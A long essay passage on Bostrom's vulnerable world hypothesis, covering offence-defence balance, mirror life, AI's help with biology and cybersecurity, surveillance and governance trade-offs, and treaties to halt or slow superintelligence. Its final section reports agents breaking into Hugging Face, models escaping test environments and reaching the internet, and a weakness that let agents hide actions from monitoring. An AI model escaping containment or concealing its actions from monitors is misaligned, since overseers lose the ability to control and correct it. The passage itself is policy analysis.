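| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

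When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two mostly find different ones. Later the defender benefits, having found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along half a border provides less than half the protection of a complete one, because the invader can go round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940.

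The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that the two sides search independently, and that a defender who finds a flaw also fixes it. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But the pattern disappears if only one side increases its effort. If the attacker's effort rises to 9 while the defender's stays at 1, the attacker gets 8.1 usable flaws.

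The number of flaws matters too. With a million flaws instead of ten, an effort of 1,000 on each side would leave the attacker with 999 usable ones, and the defender would have barely begun to catch up. Biology may be more like this, because there are far more possible pathogens than anyone could make vaccines for. Defenders would do better with measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air.

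### Biology: mirror life and laboratory novices

Mirror life is perhaps the clearest candidate for a black ball that scientists have identified before anyone could make it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each main kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such a bacterium might have few natural predators and might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which evolved to recognise ordinary molecules. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections spreading through many species at once.

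In Bostrom's terms, mirror life could be a Type-0 vulnerability if a laboratory released it by accident, or a Type-1 vulnerability if it became easy enough for someone to make on purpose. Mirror bacteria might be harmless because they could struggle to find food they can digest, but the scientists thought that some might find enough, and making one to find out would be reckless. They estimated that doing so would take at least a decade and a large investment, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe.

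Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. They have not found an easy answer, because mirror-image molecules on their own don't reproduce and could make long-lasting medicines. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes such molecules, has argued against broad limits on the research while a complete mirror organism remains far off.

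This case is more hopeful than Bostrom's story about Szilard, who could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop without revealing the secret. The biologists published their reasons, and many of the people best placed to build a mirror cell agreed not to. But they gave up little by agreeing, because nobody was close to succeeding, no company depended on the product, and no government was racing to make it. A voluntary agreement among specialists would protect people much less if better tools let thousands of laboratories make a mirror cell.

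AI could be one of those tools. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that the main obstacle to making biological weapons had been the difficulty of the laboratory work, not obtaining materials. Much of the skill needed for that work comes from practice, so an AI that can answer exam questions about biology may not be able to teach it.

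*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure.

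Those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. People with AI did somewhat better on most tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

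The result is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into specialists, as the tutor in the earlier example of a vulnerable world would have to. It is weaker evidence about AI today, because the models have improved a great deal since. It also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills the beginners lacked.

### Software: who gains from AI

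AI has most obviously strengthened both attackers and defenders in software. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine established arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI would affect each. The arguments include that attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, and that defenders control their own networks and can monitor them. He concluded that AI would help offence in some ways and defence in others, with no single answer to which side it favours overall.

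In 2026, AI helped defenders find and fix security flaws in the Firefox browser. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes an announcement by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that it had fixed 22 flaws in one version with help from an earlier Anthropic model and 271 in another with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the flaws were finite and that defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no flaws that an elite human researcher could not have found, but no human team could have found so many so fast.

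Holley hopes that Firefox has reached the later rows of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. To stay there, Mozilla would have to find new flaws faster than its programmers add them. Other software is probably further behind. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The slow part used to be finding flaws, and is now checking, reporting and fixing them.

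In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. He objected that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders needed to check its claims, and he denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right on that last point, keeping Mythos away from attackers would give defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped.

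A known software flaw that nobody has fixed can be more dangerous than an unknown one. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, says that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from about ten months to three hours in the past five years. Organisations take an average of 243 days to install a fix, which gives attackers about eight months to use the flaw.

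AI can write fixes as well. In a contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But a hospital still has to make sure that a fix won't stop its equipment from working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders of critical systems also need to know that an AI security tool is reliable before they use it, and there are no standard methods for testing this, while attackers can use a tool that often fails.

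This disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. Even when defenders got credit only for fixes that kept their services running, their success rate was not statistically significantly different from the attackers'. This counts against the idea that attackers must always win, but it doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. A small trial can miss a real difference, and the defending agents didn't face practical obstacles such as having to persuade a hospital to shut down a scanner.

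The gains are likely to be uneven. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the long-run advantage Garfinkel and Dafoe describe for defenders depends on investment in defence, which many organisations don't make. Healey expects AI to help mainly the customers of big technology companies and the "security one percent", who have the money and skill to use it. Medical devices, factory controls and home routers will often not benefit.

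Healey expects attackers to gain first and defenders perhaps later, as happened a generation ago. In January 2003 a program called SQL Slammer scanned over 90 per cent of the internet in less than ten minutes, and the investment bank where he worked had to disconnect for a week. By one estimate, such programs cost the world more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004. Attacks like this became less common partly because Microsoft took 8,500 employees off new Windows features and spent two months retraining its staff to write secure software.

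That history supports Tabarrok's view that defenders adjust, but it also shows that adjusting takes years and can be very expensive. Society could learn from SQL Slammer because nobody died and engineers could repair the computers, but it could not learn from a sufficiently deadly pathogen in the same way. A favourable long-run balance in software is therefore little evidence of one in biology.

### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

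Even if some technologies favour destruction, slowing progress would also delay cures and higher incomes. Clancy tries to weigh these benefits against the dangers. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then supposes that science will at some point make engineered pandemics much more likely, beginning a "time of perils", and that faster science would make that period start sooner.

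Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, Clancy finds that faster science does more good than harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population. Forecasts from a tournament of 170 superforecasters and subject experts imply far fewer deaths, so with that risk excluded, the benefits of science comfortably outweigh the harms.

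Adding a small chance that civilisation ends can reverse the result. The experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, one version of the model implies that we shouldn't speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, one would have to value the distant future enormously to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nobody can yet check which group is right. His model also covers only biological dangers, so we can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI.

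Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell ask instead, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), whether faster growth would lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They assume that technology can create danger but that society can give up some consumption to reduce it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. In many versions of the model, annual risk therefore rises at first and later falls, and faster growth shortens the dangerous period.

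Faster growth could reduce the total risk of catastrophe by shortening a dangerous period. If the period has a 0.2 per cent risk each year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If faster growth shortens the period to 50 years without changing the annual risk, the total falls to about 10 per cent. But if faster growth also doubles the annual risk, the total stays at about 18 per cent, and if it triples the annual risk, the total rises to about 26 per cent.

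The answer depends on whether the danger comes from each year people spend with a technology or from each new invention. Faster growth shortens the time people spend with a dangerous technology, but it doesn't make new inventions safer.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's more hopeful result also depends on society choosing its safety spending sensibly. Clancy cites some evidence that richer countries spend more on safety, including a growing share of research spending on health. But a patient who pays for a medicine gets most of the benefit, while a country that pays to prevent a pandemic or a reckless AI launch shares the benefit with everyone else. Countries may therefore spend too little on preventing worldwide disasters however rich they become, and growth could then keep adding to the danger without ever bringing the safer period predicted by the model.

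## Can a vulnerable world be made safe without tyranny?

Getting richer won't make a vulnerable world safe if countries spend too little on preventing worldwide disasters. Bostrom considers four other ways to stabilise such a world, which means changing it so that a dangerous technology doesn't lead to catastrophe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, creating extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks the first two offer only limited protection. Policing and global governance could protect against much more, but somebody would have to hold the power they require.

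### Four routes to stabilisation

| Route | Easy mass destruction (Type-1) | Incentives for powerful actors (Type-2a) | Many small harms (Type-2b) | Hidden accident (Type-0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting technology | Buys time | Buys time | Buys time | Helps if people happen to avoid the dangerous experiment |
| Changing motives | Little help, except while few people can use the technology | Could help a lot | Helps only if the temptation is small | No help |
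| Preventive policing | Essential | Might make things worse | Sometimes useful | Little help |
| Global governance | Necessary if some states won't police their people | Essential | Stops states from leaving the effort to others | Little help |

Bostrom says little about how these routes would affect hidden accidents, so the last column mostly follows from his definition of them as bad luck rather than a failure to cooperate.

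Since Bostrom regards a complete halt to invention as a catastrophe in its own right, he favours "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could also make bombs easier to build. He would speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. The order of invention matters even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the weapon does.

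Scientists sometimes defend dangerous research by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Bostrom answers that if their work makes no difference to when a discovery arrives, they are wasting their time, and if it does, even a month's delay could matter.

Changing motives would help most when only a few states can do the damage. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between two countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help less with a Type-2b problem, where huge numbers of people are tempted to do something harmful. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a gain of 2 per cent of their income rather than 1 per cent, that would prevent disaster only if the harmful action paid between 1 and 2 per cent.

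Policing deals with individuals and global governance with states, and some dangers require both. If one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens closely would endanger everyone, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. But better policing at home may make war between states worse. He points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

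Global governance in Bostrom's sense has to settle only the disputes that could devastate civilisation, so it need not mean a world government. It could, for instance, order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Bostrom adds that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would also be enough to address the vulnerability. This is uncomfortable because it shows how little he says in his argument about whether the power would be legitimate.

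### Why halving the number of dangerous people does so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate is this low because so little is known about future weapons. Suppose that 1,000 people are able and willing to use some new weapon. Devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one to all 1,000 of them. If nobody knows how many it would take, it is reasonable to treat the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 as equally likely.

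Halving the residual to 500 people prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. On a scale where each factor of ten has the same width, a factor of two has a width of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across k factors of ten, the reduction in risk is therefore:

0.30 ÷ k

In the example k is 3, so the risk falls by 10 per cent. If k were 6, it would fall by 5 per cent. Bostrom's range, from a million deaths to the death of everyone alive, covers about four factors of ten, so the risk would fall by 7 or 8 per cent.

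Larger reductions in the residual would help more, but halving the risk would require about 97 per cent of the dangerous people to change their minds when k is 3, and 99.9 per cent when k is 6. The formula can also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that the residual is no larger than the highest number of people an attack might need. If there are already more than twice that many dangerous people, halving their number would not reduce the risk.

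Screening can still be useful early on. A new biological technique may at first work only in a few specialised laboratories, and better checks on their staff could delay its misuse by several years.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If the wearer seems to be doing something suspicious, a "freedom officer" checks the pictures and can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encryption doesn't hide what people type, because the cameras record them typing it.

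The system has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, a hundred random citizens see an anonymous version of the recording, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

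Bostrom says that if the surveillance system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published the paper in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the system would have cost nearly $1.1 trillion a year. That was about 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). Growth and inflation have since brought the figure at market rates down to about 1 per cent. The $140 is a supposition about future prices, not an estimate of what the system would cost today.

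Money may be a smaller obstacle than reliability. Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, and all of them try to destroy a city. If the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight cities would be lost. That would be horrific, but civilisation would probably survive. If a single attack could devastate civilisation, stopping 99.9 per cent would be almost useless. To keep the chance of any attack succeeding below 1 per cent, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

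A system that sensitive would probably raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have about 800,000 innocent people to check daily. Bostrom expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He is predicting how frightened people would react, not recommending the policy.

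### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to set up mass surveillance after a black ball appears, which would otherwise be an obvious compromise. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction the next. The world might then have days or even hours to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

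Global governance could take even longer. Decades of negotiation produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though everyone accepted that nuclear war was a danger. Countries did cooperate to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but replacing a chemical is much easier than giving up a weapon that might decide a war.

Bostrom therefore suggests that a society could build the capacity for intense surveillance in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government might activate the full system. To reduce the danger, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent groups must agree before the system can operate and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic.

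Bostrom writes that the possibility of a vulnerable world gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons might outweigh. He leaves open whether they would be desirable overall, so his argument is not a recommendation to build the Panopticon. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the background of some laboratory workers and protecting whistleblowers. He also suggests that countries could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, rather than letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

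But Bostrom also writes that a *general* ability to cope with easy mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, perhaps before anyone invents the technology. Narrower measures would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while, so readers who find the paper alarming have some basis for it in the text.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is almost entirely about reducing the risk of devastation, so it doesn't settle whether surveillance is worth the added risk of tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that civilisation will meet a devastating technology, and that a surveillance system would prevent the disaster half the time. The system would reduce the risk of devastation by 10 percentage points. It might be worth building if it raised the risk of a lasting worldwide tyranny by 5 points, but probably not if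 it raised that risk by 15, unless devastation would be much worse than tyranny.

### Whether anyone could be trusted with the power

Sears (2020) argues in *Existential security* that security policy should aim to protect humankind, and that a focus on national security could make threats to human survival worse. For example, a government that could launch a safe first strike has a reason to attack if it cares only about its own country, but not if it cares about humanity. Sears's proposal supports Bostrom's case for global governance more than it supports domestic surveillance.

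Hobson and Corry (2023), replying to Sears in *Existential security*, ask what happens when people apply the logic of security to all of humanity. Leaders who convince the public that its survival is at stake can justify measures that it would normally reject. The emergency may never end if the threat is a technology that someone might invent one day, whereas an emergency caused by an invading army ends when the army leaves. Hobson and Corry also fear that a global security elite would claim to speak for humanity while protecting the interests of the most powerful countries.

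In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković thinks Bostrom's critics have misunderstood him, because his measures become more intrusive only as the threat grows, and the Panopticon is meant only for a world that needs it. This is a fair defence of how Bostrom would use surveillance, but a weaker defence of building the surveillance system, because he wants it ready before anyone knows how large the threat is.

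Bostrom's better reply is that he supports only the power to stop things that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as mass murder. But a camera that can record someone making a bomb can also record someone printing a leaflet. Rules and encryption might stop officials from looking at the leaflet, but somebody would have to enforce the rules against the people who run the system.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives examples of what governments do in emergencies. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, and it became the basis of a vast surveillance network. The danger of nuclear war was the justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after controlling for the disaster's severity.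 That may be partly because governments that are coping badly use more powers, but the study is still a reason not to assume that more power saves lives.

"Democratising Risk" argues that ordinary people should decide which risks are worth taking, through citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. It argues that varied groups make better decisions than small groups of similar experts, and that democracies are good at avoiding famine and less likely to go to war. The paper calls surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is stronger than anything he says, but this doesn't affect its main point that even a correct argument for surveillance wouldn't give its author the right to choose it for everyone else.

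Bostrom could accept most of this. If a crisis might leave only hours to act, citizens would have to deliberate beforehand, and the Patriot Act supports his view that governments design surveillance badly when they rush. Requiring several independent groups to approve each use of the system would also let assemblies or courts block it. But democracy doesn't guarantee that people will reject tyranny. A majority might vote for the Panopticon if Bostrom is right about how people would react to the loss of a few cities.

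Tabarrok objects that a government with the power to prevent disasters won't necessarily use it to do so. Many states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they could easily stop. Some of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. He also applies instrumental convergence to states. Whatever its goals, a world government would have to stay in power to achieve them, so it would have reasons to crush its opponents, hold back inventions that might help them and develop terrible weapons.

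None of those massacres or famines killed 15 per cent of humanity, as Tabarrok acknowledges, but no past government had worldwide power or AI to enforce its orders. Bostrom himself warns that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, it could be "game over" for political progress. His defenders reply that countries could set up strong controls over a single danger, such as engineered pathogens, without creating a world government, and could relax them when the danger passed. Tabarrok reasonably doubts that a state would give up such powers, but this objection is much stronger against a single authority with general powers than against inspectors who may enter only certain laboratories.

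### Alternatives that need less control

Differential technological development is an alternative to the Panopticon, but Cremer and Kemp ask why anyone thinks it would work better than simple bans. Speeding up some technologies and slowing others requires people to know years ahead which ones will be dangerous. Countries have restrained technology before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against the military use of such methods seems to have curtailed further research.

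The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom opposes halting *all* invention, but he wants researchers to avoid bioweapons altogether and favours strengthening the treaty that bans them. A ban requires people to identify the danger in advance. Where they can, as with mirror life, it makes sense to stop the research rather than just slow it.

Buterin's "defensive acceleration" puts more weight on speeding up protective technology, such as the cleaner air and early detection of disease that he proposed in his reply to *AI 2027*. One advantage is that people can build defences without giving anyone the power to watch everybody or halt research. Defences also compare well with attempts to change motives. If a defence cut the deaths from each attack tenfold, it would take ten times as many attackers to do the same damage to civilisation. On the assumptions behind Bostrom's estimate,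 this would reduce the risk as much as removing 90 per cent of the residual, which is a reduction of a third when k is 3.

But inventing a defence doesn't protect anyone until people use it. If scientists discovered a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day, the pathogen could spread long before everyone had been vaccinated. Some dangers may have no adequate defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear explosions may be one of them.

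Societal adaptation means preparing people and institutions for harmful uses of AI. It assumes that AI will spread whatever governments do. Kapoor and Narayanan favour one version, resilience, which suits cyberattacks and other harms that people can recover and learn from but offers much less protection against a disaster that is overwhelming the first time it happens.

Ćirković would start earlier, by mapping the technologies that people might invent. The map would resemble the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what a player must invent before each new technology becomes available. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as largely random and then tries to control its results. Ćirković would rather find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there. He compares the task to repairing a car, which seems hopeless to the owner but is routine for a mechanic who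 knows how the parts fit together.

The comparison with a mechanic is too hopeful. Mechanics understand cars because people have built and broken millions of them, while nobody has experience of technologies that don't exist. A good map could also be dangerous because it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look, and keeping it secret would raise the same difficulty Szilard faces in Bostrom's easy nukes story. A rough map of which fields research funders should treat with caution might still be worth having.

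Ćirković also proposes reducing totalitarianism, because he thinks it produces many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance makes a society more totalitarian, which radicalises more people and so creates a need for more surveillance.

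A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and the members of Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. Bostrom's estimate also limits how much the proposal could achieve. Even if totalitarianism caused half of the residual, ending it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Ćirković replies that this would still gain time. The same arithmetic makes his vicious circle less frightening, because doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes. There are much better reasons to oppose totalitarianism, including that a tyrant with modern weapons might be more dangerous than anyone he radicalised.

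| Approach | Where it helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Dangers that people can foresee and defend against | Hidden accidents, and weapons that keep their advantage over any defence |
| Defensive acceleration | Pathogens and cyberattacks | Attacks with no good defence, and races between states or companies |
| Societal adaptation to AI | Repeated harms from which society can recover | A devastating first attack, and an AI that takes over |
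| Map of technologies | Dangers that careful study can reveal | Surprises, and people who ignore the map or misuse it |
| Reducing totalitarianism | Aggressive regimes, and some lone attackers | Attackers with other motives, accidents and many small harms |

None of these approaches reliably stops a race between powerful states or companies. Stopping one requires an agreement that the competitors can enforce on one another. Enforcement need not involve watching ordinary people, because inspectors can concentrate on a few governments, companies and large sites.

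Safety without tyranny is hardest to achieve when mass destruction is easy. If making a pathogen requires skilled people and special equipment, governments can monitor laboratories and the companies that sell DNA, but if anyone can make one from things in a kitchen, governments would have to monitor people's homes. The best way to avoid choosing between that surveillance and the risk of an attack is to keep dangerous techniques from becoming so easy. This gives governments a reason to control DNA synthesis machines and AI that can coach beginners while there are still few enough suppliers to watch.

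## Whether to halt, slow, deter or lead the building of superintelligence

Only a few companies can build the most powerful AI, so governments could watch them fairly easily. But the companies and their governments are racing one another. Some people want to halt the race by treaty, and others want to slow it. A third proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead, and a fourth is for a careful developer or country to win the race.

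### When racing is rational

Suppose countries A and B can each either hold back until superintelligence is safer or race to build it. For illustration, each values the future at 100 if its own superintelligence leads, 80 if the two countries share the lead, 40 if the other country leads, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both hold back, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone always leads. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each leads half the time, so the future is worth 70 to each on average.

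Multiplying these values by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the payoffs below, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 76, 76 | 32, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 32 | 42, 42 |

If B holds back, A gets 80 by racing and 76 by holding back. If B races, A gets 42 by racing and 32 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so each ends up with 42 instead of the 76 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as one.

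The result depends on how dangerous each side thinks racing is. If a lone racer had a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, racing alone would be worth only 70, so A would prefer to hold back as long as B did too. A should race only if it thought B was more than 30 per cent likely to race. If any race had a 95 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, A should hold back unless it was about 98 per cent sure that B was racing. Two governments that both agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would have little reason to race, but a government that thinks the risk is small has a strong reason to do so.

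Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to join the race. Cheating is then worth 80 − 38d and holding back is worth 76, so holding back is better if d is above about 11 per cent. Such a low chance is enough only because undetected cheating is worth just 4 more than holding back. If leading were worth 120 instead of 100, d would have to be above about 42 per cent.

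Inspections would also reassure an honest country that it wouldn't be left with 32. But a real race has more than two competitors, and some leaders may care more about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe.

### Halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence*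 (plex, 2025) cited polling in which 64 per cent of people opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

The statement doesn't explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to enforce the ban. A month later, researchers at MIRI tried to work out enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, the agreement relies heavily on verification.

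Limits on training are attractive because training uses a lot of chips, and inspectors can count chips but not ideas. But a limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence might be hard to verify. The House version of a bill now before the US Congress would pause work on AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A thousand chips of the kind in Karnofsky's calculation, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach that total in about four months. They would fit in one modest building, which is much easier to hide than the giant data centres that companies use.

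Better training methods also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 10²⁵ in two years. Scher and colleagues therefore have a good reason to propose restricting research as well as training, but research is harder to inspect because a few people working on a promising idea look much like any other office workers.

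Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most mental fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of less capable systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

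Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that both versions went to committee and that Sanders said in December he would revive the legislation in January.

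A halt makes most sense to people who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that nobody will solve alignment soon. Its main weakness is that a country that stops alone might let a rival take the lead. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues propose bringing both leading countries into the agreement from the start, though they acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. A national ban could still make a treaty easier to negotiate, since the government would be asking others only to accept limits it had already placed on its own companies. But the government would also have given up something to bargain with.

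### Slow

People who want to slow down usually think researchers can make superintelligence safe given enough time. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They included Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start a rival.

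The statement asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement was easy to sign because a company can always say that point has not arrived. The best argument for it is that companies and governments can't invent verification methods in the middle of an emergency, much as Bostrom argued about surveillance.

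Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace in an essay that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. AI, he wrote, had gone in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A slowdown would give political institutions more time, but they would have to act quickly to bring it about.

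Companies also slowed down by themselves in 2026:

- In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
- In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
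- Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks. It said that it had made this decision independently of any safety incidents, as InfoCom reports.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The pause therefore improved security, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

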